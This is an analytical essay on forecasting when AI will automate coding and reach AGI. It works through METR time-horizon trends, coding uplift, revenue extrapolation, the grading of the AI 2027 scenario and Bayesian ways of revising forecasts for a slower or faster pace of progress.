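Forecasters now use a doubling time of roughly four months. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index is rising by 15 points a year, which also implies a doubling about every four months, using Naam's figure of about five points per doubling.

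Whether this speed will last depends on what caused it. After METR's January update, one forecaster argued that the cause was reinforcement learning, which AI companies had scaled up quickly from a small share of their computing budgets. They can't keep scaling it up that quickly once it takes up a large share, so he expected a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. In the example, if doublings take four months for one more year and seven months after that, the wait is 56 months.

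The opposing argument is that AI now speeds up its own development. METR studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own capability index, the speedup was 1.9x (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed about 80% of it to AI use. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would roughly halve.

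METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but had little confidence in that conclusion. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that a slowdown began in 2026.

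Benchmark trends are a weaker guide to 2028. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that if extra research labour from AI has already doubled the speed of progress, computing power can't limit progress as much as some economists believed. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

Assumptions about how much AI will speed up research can move a forecast by years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model did, in large part because the team expected AI to speed up research less in the years before coding is fully automated.

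### Which horizon would be enough?

Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC. A company could do without human engineers only if AI could handle every essential part of their work. A time horizon is an average over tasks that METR could build and score. An AI might succeed at most year-long tasks with a clear goal and still need a person to notice that the goal was wrong. But an AI with a horizon of a few weeks might be enough if companies could split long projects into short, checkable pieces.

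The required horizon is a loose estimate. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, which moves the arrival date about six months earlier if each doubling takes four months.

This kind of revision can easily count the same evidence twice. A strong new model already moves the forecast arrival date closer by raising the current horizon. Forecasters should also lower the required horizon only if the model is more useful than they would expect at its horizon. Kokotajlo may have had that in mind, since coding agents had also become much more popular and useful in practice, but the AI Futures Project gave only the model's impressiveness as his reason.

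Other people's requirements differ much more. Greenblatt's forecast used month-long tasks, with a further delay afterwards. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's model, a critic quoted a median requirement of 125 years, but argued that 14 years would be enough, based on how fast AI was taking over research work. One month and 125 years are more than ten doublings apart.

### Superexponential growth

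In the calculations so far, every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for $n$ doublings is then

$$4+4(0.9)+4(0.9)^2+\dots=4\times\frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9}=40\,(1-0.9^n)\ \text{months}$$

For 9.3 doublings this comes to 25 months. As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 40 months however many doublings you add. The horizon therefore passes every finite level within 40 months. These are the waits for several requirements, starting from 3.1 hours and counting 2,000 hours to a work-year:

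| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | 7 months each | 4 months each | 4 months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 40 months | 23 months | 18 months |
| One year | 9.3 | 65 months | 37 months | 25 months |
| Three years | 10.9 | 76 months | 44 months | 27 months |
| 125 years | 16.3 | 114 months | 65 months | 33 months |

With constant four-month doublings, raising the required time horizon from one year to 125 years adds 28 months to the forecast. If the doublings speed up, it adds only eight months. The exact time horizon required therefore matters little to a forecaster who is confident in superexponential growth.

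There is a good argument that growth in time horizons must eventually become superexponential. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI could have an infinite time horizon, because it could do any task that human experts can, however long. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if AGI arrives, the doublings must speed up first, but that could happen next year or just before AGI. It's also plausible that going from one-year to two-year projects takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

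The data can't yet show whether the doublings are speeding up. In the example, the first three doublings take 12 months at a constant rate and 10.8 months if they speed up. That five-week difference is very hard to detect when the uncertainty interval around a single model's horizon can span a factor of ten. But the two forecasts for when the horizon reaches a work-year are a year apart.

More aggressive curves are easier to test. After GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A commenter considered this strong evidence against a superexponential curve from *AI 2027*, which showed four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes that November, so the curve missed that date. But Claude Mythos Preview, which METR reported on in May 2026, did reach four hours, though on the enlarged suite. Progress was about five months behind the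 curve, which is much weaker evidence against it than there seemed to be in 2025.

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original study, thinks forecasts shouldn't depend so heavily on this. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he complained about one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". It determines whether each doubling is easier or harder than the last, and changing it could move AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to pin down the parameter. By August, the AI Futures Project also counted disagreement about superexponential growth among the method's huge weaknesses.

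### The gap between the benchmark and AGI

A model that reached a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks might still be unable to replace a company's engineers, let alone its researchers, partly because METR's human testers are new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues tried real tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. To replace people who know the code, AI might need a horizon 5 to 18 times longer. That would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at four months per doubling. This could overstate the delay, because an AI that can work on month-long tasks might be able to learn the code as a new employee does.

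Results from inside an AI company give a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the midpoints of these ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. This rough estimate, based on only two data points for each month, implies a doubling time of five months. That is not much slower than on METR's tasks, but the horizons themselves are far shorter. METR's January figures put o3's horizon at about two hours, so by this estimate OpenAI's agents were about as good at real research in October 2026 as the best models had been at METR's tasks a year and a half earlier.

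A constant lag of 18 months would add 18 months to the wait, but Naam thinks the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. The fitted curves also show slow growth, with an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, but those values lie well outside the range of task lengths OpenAI reported. The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work: agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

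Some of the missing abilities are hard to train. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design useful evaluations. In contrast, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. But those tasks had checkable answers, so the results don't show whether models have good judgment where nobody can check it quickly.

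Few published estimates cover the whole delay. Greenblatt estimates two years for research engineering and another 3 to 18 months for the rest of AI research, a total of 27 to 42 months after AI reaches 80% success on month-long tasks. In the example, reaching month-long tasks takes 23 months, so AI research would be fully automated after 50 to 65 months. Adding the same delay to the 37 months needed for year-long tasks would count some time twice, because his two years already include the time it takes to get from month-long tasks to longer ones. A forecaster therefore has to choose the required horizon and the delay together.

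Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project has published adjustments to the time its simulations take to get from AC to TED-AI. He gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for bottlenecks the model leaves out. He also gave each simulation a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability, because AI would also speed up chip design and production.

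### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways to forecast AC without time horizons. The one it trusts most extrapolates coding uplift minus one, which Kokotajlo estimates is doubling every 5 months. With his values of 2x now and 20x at AC, the calculation is

$$\text{wait}=5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 5\times4.25\approx21\ \text{months}$$

Counting from August 2026, AC would arrive around May 2028. The project's actual forecasts come from a fuller model, in which the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve and the growth of uplift minus one speeds up somewhat on the way to AC.

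The authors prefer uplift because they have a better idea of the value that AC requires, and because they expect its growth to stay closer to exponential. Changing one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time shows how much each matters:

| Input changed | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| AC at 32x, the fuller model's median | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 months |
| Present uplift of 4x, from Anthropic's staff survey | 13 months |
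| Present uplift of 1.2x, the top of METR's measured range | 33 months |
| Present uplift of 1.04x, the bottom of that range | 44 months |

The requirement matters much less for uplift than for time horizons, but current uplift is much harder to measure. METR can run a new model on its tasks and publish a horizon with a confidence interval. To measure uplift, researchers have to find out how long the same engineers would have taken without AI, and most available figures are the engineers' own estimates.

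Kokotajlo's doubling time comes largely from surveys at Anthropic. Staff put their uplift at 1.25x with a model from September 2025 and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Adjusting for Mythos Preview being above Anthropic's long-term trend lengthened this to around 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

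According to the forecast, employees probably overestimate their uplift, but this affects the doubling time only if the bias has grown. That's right if employees always inflate uplift minus one by the same factor, since the factor cancels when you divide one survey by the other. But the surveys weren't very alike, since the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Infobae reports that in October's informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated speedups of up to 12x. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. Putting 12x into the formula would bring AC four months later, in February 2027.

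OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the value of each person's work by about 1.7. Greenblatt had privately estimated the same figure for AI research labour in general. These are still opinions, but people probably think harder about a forced trade-off than about a request for a speedup factor.

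Kwa's METR note also uses the amount of work AI has taken over, but assumes that AI will approach full automation of AI research without ever reaching it. If AI can do a fraction $f$ of the work almost instantly, people have only $1-f$ left to do, so uplift is $1/(1-f)$. He thought $f$ was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which means an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. He then assumed that $f$ grows along an S-shaped curve with effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency).

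You can roughly check Kwa's result by hand. On a logistic curve, the log-odds $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$ rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. They must rise by 5.1 to go from 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range, to 99%. In his model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency initially grows 5-fold a year, so effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year. With the middle of his range for how easily capability turns into automation, the log-odds rise by 0.9 a year. At that rate, reaching 99% takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. Kwa's simulations, which also include AI's effect on research and slower growth in computing power after 2029, have a median in 2032.

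Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses. He doubts that anyone could test it on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. A commenter on his note questioned whether uplift would narrow the range of forecasts, since there was so little evidence about its present level or trend.

### Extrapolating revenue

The AI Futures Project's remaining method uses the annualized revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The project extends this relationship and guesses how much a company would be earning when it reached AC. Revenue should reflect whether AI is useful in practice, and it is easier to measure than the hours engineers save or lose by using AI.

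The required level is again hard to set, because nobody knows how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than to train new models. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expect this to slow and use five- to sevenfold a year as their median for current growth. At that rate, each tenfold increase in the revenue they think an Automated Coder requires would move its predicted arrival back by 14 to 17 months.

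The three methods gave similar dates for AC. The authors found this mildly encouraging, and it made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in his forecast. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters, and they admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. The agreement also depends on how horizons grow. If the 3.1-hour horizon in the example belonged to a model from April 2026, doublings that speed up by 10% each time would reach a work-year around May 2028, the same month as Kokotajlo's uplift calculation. Constant four-month doublings would reach it in May 2029.

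## If progress is slower than expected, how much longer should the median become?

If AI is progressing at half the expected speed and nothing else has changed, the remaining wait for AGI doubles. In general, the new wait is the old wait divided by the pace, which is the actual speed divided by the expected speed. At a pace of 0.65, an eight-year wait becomes 12.3 years. This revision is usually too large, because a year or so of results measures the pace imprecisely and some shortfalls cause only a fixed delay.

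### Dividing the wait by the pace

Suppose AGI is a distance $L$ away, in whatever unit suits the forecast, such as doublings of the time horizon. A forecaster who expects a speed of $v$ expects to wait $W=L/v$. If the actual speed is $pv$, the wait becomes

$$W'=\frac{L}{pv}=\frac{W}{p}$$

Progress can speed up or slow down between stages, as long as it is slower than the forecast by the same factor at every stage. If a forecaster expected one stage to take a year and the next to take three months, at half speed the first takes two years and the second takes six months. The rest of her distribution stretches by the same factor as the median. At 0.65 times the expected pace, a 25% chance of AGI within 4 years becomes a 25% chance within 6.2 years.

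Project managers use the same arithmetic. *The earned schedule* (Anbari, 2012) describes a 40-week project that is only 40% complete after 20 weeks. The plan was to reach that point in week 16. If the cause of the delay is over, the project will finish four weeks late, in week 44. If work continues at 80% of the planned speed, the project will take 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 weeks in total.

The 50 weeks are counted from the start of the project. At week 20, 24 weeks of planned work remain, including 4 that should already be finished, and they will take 30 weeks at the current pace. Dividing only the 20 weeks left on the original schedule by the pace would give week 45, which is too early because it leaves out the overdue work. AGI forecasters can make the same mistake by dividing the time left until their old date by the pace.

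The same slowdown adds more years to a long wait than to a short one. At 0.8 times the expected pace, a four-year wait grows by one year and a twelve-year wait by three. When progress goes as expected, each passing year takes one year off both. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a reader noticed that the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median waits for TED-AI was still about the same number of years, but the ratio between the waits had grown. The passage of time alone would produce this pattern, so it needn't mean that they disagree more about the speed of progress.

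### Estimating from the share of the distance covered

An older version of the method estimates the speed from past progress. If a field has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance to human-level AI in $t$ years, the rest will take $t(1-f)/f$ years at the same speed. Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) that AI had come 5–10% of the way in the previous twenty years, at least in the area he knew best. His figures imply another 180 to 380 years, and he concluded that AI probably had at least a century to go at current rates.

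He then asked specialists about their own subfields. Many of their answers were close to his, but Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at under 1%, Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%, and Boi Faltings said constraint solving had passed human level twenty years earlier.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolated these answers and those from a larger survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016. The median wait, counted from 2020, was 372 years in Hanson's sample of about 15 people and 36 years in the 2016 survey. Experience accounted for some of the difference. In the 2016 survey, answers from people with at least 20 years in their subfield implied a wait of 142 years, compared with 24 years for people with less than 10. AI Impacts suggested that most of the progress might have been recent, in which case people with long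 careers would be averaging in slower, earlier decades. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents did think progress was accelerating.

The unit of distance makes an even bigger difference. Suppose the time horizon has grown from 2 seconds to 20 hours in seven years, and AGI requires 2,000 hours. At the same pace, AI has covered 1% of the distance and needs another 693 years if we measure in hours, but has covered about 70% and needs about three more years if we measure in doublings. Someone asked what percentage of the distance AI has covered may have either scale in mind, or neither.

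Hanson later wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that AGI probably won't arrive until 2150 and that people are bad at judging how far AI has to go. Their poor judgment is a good reason to distrust both very short timelines and his 2150 estimate.

### The grading of AI 2027

The authors of *AI 2027* could compare reality with their own scenario, which had dates and numbers in it. Their method has four steps:

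1. Write a detailed trajectory of how you think the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the trajectory, and if so, how fast.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

The third step includes a condition. If events have taken a different course altogether, there is no meaningful pace to measure.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule and that the quantitative ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence happens over the course of 2027. Counting from April 2025, when the scenario came out, gives these dates:

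| | In the scenario | Months from April 2025 | Months at 65% pace | New date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins | Start of 2027 | 21 | 32 | Late 2027 |
| Takeoff ends | End of 2027 | 33 | 51 | Mid-2029 |

The project also expected progress to slow down further, because it doubted that AI companies' training compute or research staff could keep growing as rapidly as they have been. To estimate the effect, it set up its AI Futures Model so that the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if this growth continued. Adding the slowdown moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

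A rough calculation by hand gives similar dates. Suppose progress continues at its 2025 speed until the end of 2026 and then drops to 70% of that speed. The 11 months still needed to reach the start of the takeoff become 16, which puts it in May 2028. The 30 months needed to reach the end become 43, which puts it in July 2030. The end moves further because more of the wait comes after the slowdown. (The project's model left out AI's effect on hardware research, which would make the takeoff shorter.)

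### How much the pace varied

The 65% figure is an average over measures that disagreed widely:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% rising to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 0.2 |
| 80% time horizon | Curve on the original graph | METR's measurements | 0.66 |
| 80% time horizon | Central curve from the April 2025 model | METR's measurements | 1.04 |
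| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Uplift in AI software research | 1.9x by the end of 2026 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was at the start | 0.17 |

(The paces for SWE-bench and valuation are rough calculations from the other columns.)

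The time horizon appears twice because the graph the project originally shared contained an error. METR's measurements were the same in both comparisons, but progress was a third slower than one curve predicted and slightly faster than the other predicted. The choice of curve will matter more by the end of 2026. The scenario's original timelines model implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by then, while a trajectory in the newer model that matches the scenario's speed reaches about a year.

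The pace of progress on SWE-bench depends heavily on which scores and which period you use. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credited Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in late September, close to the 85% predicted for August. That score came from a setup that makes many attempts in parallel and picks one. A commenter objected to counting it, but showed that progress was behind the prediction even with it included. Scores had risen by 12 points in six months instead of the predicted 15 in five, which is 0.67 times the predicted pace. Since May, they had risen by only 1.8 points in four months, or 0.15 times the predicted pace.

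Another commenter there estimated that the scenario's first four months of progress had taken five months, so the 21 months to the start of 2027 would take 26. The same commenter calculated that they would take 28 months if progress were "33% slower". That is right if "33% slower" means that everything takes 33% longer, which is 0.75 times the scenario's pace. If it means that the pace is 33% lower, or 0.67 times the scenario's, they would take 31 months.

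The estimate also depends on how you average the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, so the project averaged within categories first to limit compute's weight. That gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84% the takeoff would begin in May 2027, and at 58% in April 2028.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, its preferred figure, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his AC forecast one month earlier because of it.

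Some of the improvement since February came from changes in the grading. The project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the very slow SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It kept a survey measure of public attention to AI, which turned out to be the scenario's worst prediction. Leaving that measure out would have given earlier dates, and one author later conceded in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that they perhaps should have done so, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

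The condition in step three was also harder to meet by August. The scenario had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors saw no sign that it had. This has little effect on an estimate of when American companies will automate coding, but a forecast that depended on a Chinese–American race would need changes beyond a slower pace.

### Slower than whose forecast?

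*AI 2027* was faster than most of its authors' medians, so a pace of 0.65 against the scenario may not be slow compared with what a forecaster expected. For example, someone in April 2025 might have put her median for full coding automation at the end of 2028, 45 months away, compared with 21 months in the scenario. If she expected the scenario's events to happen in order but more slowly, she expected a pace of 21/45, or 0.47. A measured pace of 0.65 would then be good reason to move her date earlier.

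Other people with late dates expected the first part of the scenario to happen on time. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* wrote that his technical expectations didn't differ much from the scenario's until the start of 2027, when AI begins to automate research without humans. For him, progress at 0.65 times the scenario's pace in 2025 was slower than expected. Before applying the rule, a forecaster has to work out what her forecast implied for the period she is grading.

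### Why the full factor is usually too large

A measured pace is the true pace plus some error. If the measurement is unusually low, the true pace is probably slow, but the error probably also lowered the measurement. The best estimate of the true pace is therefore between the measured pace and the one the forecaster expected.

It's easiest to calculate this with logarithms, which treat half speed and double speed as equally large surprises. Let the forecaster's uncertainty about the logarithm of the true pace be a normal distribution centred on zero (a pace of 1), with standard deviation $\tau$. Let the measurement add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Bayes' rule then gives

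$$W'=\frac{W}{p^{\,w}},\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $p$ is the measured pace. The weight $w$ is the forecaster's prior variance divided by the total variance. With perfect measurement $w$ is 1 and the full rule applies, and with a worthless measurement it is 0 and the wait stays the same.

In an invented example, a forecaster has a median wait of eight years and a prior standard deviation of 0.4, which means she gives about a two-thirds chance that the true pace is between 0.67 and 1.49. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, so her weight on the measurement is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64. If she measures a pace of 0.65, her new estimate is 0.65 to the power 0.64, or 0.76. Her median wait becomes 10.5 years, rather than the 12.3 she would get by taking the measurement at face value.

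The result depends on how noisy the measurement is:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Weight | Adjusted pace | New median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 9.1 years |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 10.5 years |
| 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 11.7 years |
| None | 1 | 0.65 | 12.3 years |

The weight depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations. A forecaster who was very sure of her expected pace, with a prior standard deviation of 0.2, would also have a weight of 0.31 at the middle noise level.

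Noise in the measured pace usually shrinks as the measuring period gets longer. A benchmark result one month ahead of the underlying trend changes the measured pace a lot over four months and very little over four years. Adding more benchmarks helps less than it might seem, because many share the same flaws. If they all overstate how useful AI is in practice, averaging them doesn't remove the error.

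Construction researchers have tested a similar adjustment on real projects. (Treating a measurement as truth plus noise is common in that field. *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) generates its test data by adding normal noise to each activity's true duration.) Ottaviani, De Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Project Estimates at Completion through Progress-Based Performance Factors*, compared 71 ways of forecasting on 65 construction projects that had strayed from their plans. Their simplest progress-based formula is

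$$\text{pace used}=(1-s)\times1+s\times p$$

where $s$ is the share of the project already complete. Early on, the forecaster mostly trusts the plan. Later she mostly trusts the measured pace. Formulas of this kind gave more accurate forecasts of cost and duration than the standard ones.

The formula would have produced a much smaller revision to *AI 2027* at the end of 2025. After nine months at a pace of 0.65, progress had covered 5.9 of the 21 months to the takeoff, or 28%. The formula then gives a pace of 0.90 for the remaining 15.1 months. They would take 17 months at that pace, so the takeoff would begin around the end of May 2027 instead of late 2027.

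AI forecasters should probably move further than that. A builder's plan draws on experience with many similar buildings, and nobody has built AGI before. A scenario's forecast should therefore start from a wide prior, which gives the measurement more weight under the weighted rule. But I would be surprised if the right weight after nine months were close to 1, given how much the individual measures disagreed.

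### When the starting level was wrong

The 0.17 for uplift in the February grading came mostly from a mistake about the starting point, so it is a poor measure of speed. *AI 2027* was written before METR published its study finding that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and it overestimated uplift in early 2025. The AI Futures Project later explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about where it had thought uplift was in early 2025. If 0.17 were treated as a measure of speed, dividing 21 months by it would give more than ten years and put the start of the takeoff in mid-2035.

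If uplift started lower than expected but has been growing at the expected speed, the scenario is running about nine months late and the delay will stay fixed, so the takeoff would begin around October 2027. Multiplying the remaining wait makes sense only if the expected growth rate was wrong.

A single measurement can't tell the two apart, but a second one can. Here are two invented cases that look identical after 16 months:

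| Months since the forecast | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started four months behind: measured pace | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Started four months behind: months late | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Running at 75% speed: measured pace | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Running at 75% speed: months late | 2 | 4 | 8 |

With a level error, the measured pace rises towards 1 as the fixed delay becomes a smaller share of the time elapsed. The two gradings of *AI 2027* somewhat resemble this pattern. A pace of 0.65 at the end of 2025 means progress was about three months behind the scenario, and 0.75 in August 2026 means it was four months behind. If the delay stayed at four months, AC would arrive around May 2027, three months earlier than a constant pace of 0.75 implies. Faster progress in 2026 or the changes in the grading would also produce this pattern, so two gradings aren't enough to tell which explanation is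 right.

To avoid the problem, a forecaster can re-estimate the starting level with the same method she uses for the current level, and compare the growth between the two with the growth she expected. She should then separately correct her forecast for the error in her original estimate of the starting level.

### When growth speeds up or the work changes

The rule can also underestimate a delay. Suppose a forecaster expects the superexponential growth in the earlier example, where each doubling is 10% shorter than the last and the total wait is 25 months, but each doubling is actually only 5% shorter. The first three doublings take 11.4 months instead of 10.8, a pace of 0.95, so the rule lengthens the wait to 26 months. The true wait is 30 months, because the weaker acceleration delays later doublings more than the first three.

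A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* worried that small delays might compound if later progress depends on AI reaching certain abilities at certain times. This would happen if, for example, AI had to start speeding up research before growth in computing power slowed. If a delay only means that AI starts helping with research later, the whole scenario happens later and the ordinary rule still works.

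The measured pace may also apply to only part of the remaining time. Suppose a forecaster's eight-year median consists of six years of progress in coding and two years of something else, such as learning to choose research directions. If coding is progressing at 0.65 times the expected speed, she should divide only the six years by 0.65, which gives 9.2 + 2 = 11.2 years. To divide all eight, she needs a reason to think that whatever slowed coding will also slow the rest.

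### Why progress was slow

A deliberate pause is the clearest case where the cause of slow progress matters. Suppose a leading company stops training for two months out of six, and AI makes 3.9 months' worth of expected progress over the full six months. Progress then averages 0.65 of the expected pace over the six months, but 0.98 over the four working months. If 24 months of expected progress remain, dividing by 0.65 gives 37 months, while dividing by 0.98 gives just under 25. The pause delayed progress by about two months and is almost no evidence about how hard AGI is to build.

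A pause may be a sign that the company or its government will impose more of them. The AI Futures Project forecasts the fastest technically feasible progress, so it should count the time already lost to the pause but not the chance of another one. Someone forecasting when AGI will actually arrive should count both.

Other causes call for different treatment:

- **A failed training run** delays progress by about as long as it takes to repeat the run, unless it failed because the method has stopped working.
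- **A shortage of chips or power** slows progress until it ends, so the forecaster should divide only the part of the wait that falls within the shortage.
- **Weaker returns from existing methods** could persist or get worse, which makes this the best case for applying the full factor to the whole wait.
- **A delayed release** makes public benchmarks look slow even if the company's internal models are improving on schedule.

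People outside the companies often can't tell which of these caused a shortfall, but they can give each cause a probability, estimate the wait under each, and combine the resulting distributions. If there is an even chance that the shortfall was temporary, the median should move much less than the full rule implies.

### When progress is faster than expected

The same formula shortens the wait when the pace is above 1. At a pace of 1.5, an eight-year wait becomes 5.3 years with the full factor and 6.2 years with a weight of 0.64. With the full factor, doubling the pace removes four years and halving it adds eight, because surprises of equal size on the log scale move the median by different numbers of years.

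Early surprises, such as the ones that made Cotra's 2026 software forecasts look too conservative by February, need particular care. Suppose a year of expected progress arrives in three months. The pace is then 4, and the full rule would cut an eight-year wait to two years. With the noise at 0.6, which is reasonable for such a short period, the weighted rule cuts it to 5.2 years. If AI was further along than the forecaster thought but the speed of progress hasn't changed, she should subtract nine months from the wait.

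Benchmark scores also jump when new models are released, so progress looks faster when measured just after a strong release than just before the next one. It's better to compare one release with another, or to fit a trend through several.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in 2024–2025, which is a larger and better-documented surprise. If a forecaster's eight-year wait assumed the earlier speed, applying the full factor shortens it to 4.2 years, and applying it with a weight of 0.64 shortens it to 5.3. But a forecaster who had already switched to four-month doublings has included much of that speedup, and would count it twice if she divided by 1.9.

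## How much weight can a benchmark result bear?

Flaws in a benchmark bring the likelihood ratio of its results closer to one, so the results should move an AGI forecast less. For example, if companies train their models on a test's tasks, a high score is quite likely even if AGI is decades away.

Suppose that by a given date the best model would have a time horizon of 32 hours in a fast world and 8 hours in a slow one, which is two doublings shorter. METR then measures 32 hours. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, in doublings, of everything that can separate the measured horizon from the one the forecaster expected in each world. If these errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio in favour of the fast world is

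$$e^{2^2/(2\sigma^2)}=e^{2/\sigma^2}$$

A forecaster who gave the fast world 30% beforehand would update like this:

| Total error (doublings) | Likelihood ratio | Fast world afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 59 | 96% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 35% |

METR's measurement error for a recent top model is around 0.7 doublings. If that were the only error, one result would nearly settle the question. But independent errors add as squares, so the largest one dominates. If all the other errors together come to 2 doublings, adding METR's raises the total to only about 2.1, so even a perfect measurement would barely improve the forecast.

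### Error bars in months

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which shifts the forecast arrival date by 11 months if the horizon doubles every four months. If the true value is inside the interval, a forecast based on METR's estimate of 16 hours would be at most about four months too early or seven months too late. Other assumptions had larger effects in the earlier example, where choosing between four-month and seven-month doubling times moved the date by 28 months, and choosing between a one-month and a 125-year requirement moved it by 42 months.

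The interval is so wide because few of the tasks are hard enough. Most of the tasks METR used to estimate its original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. Enlarging the suite in January had already lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

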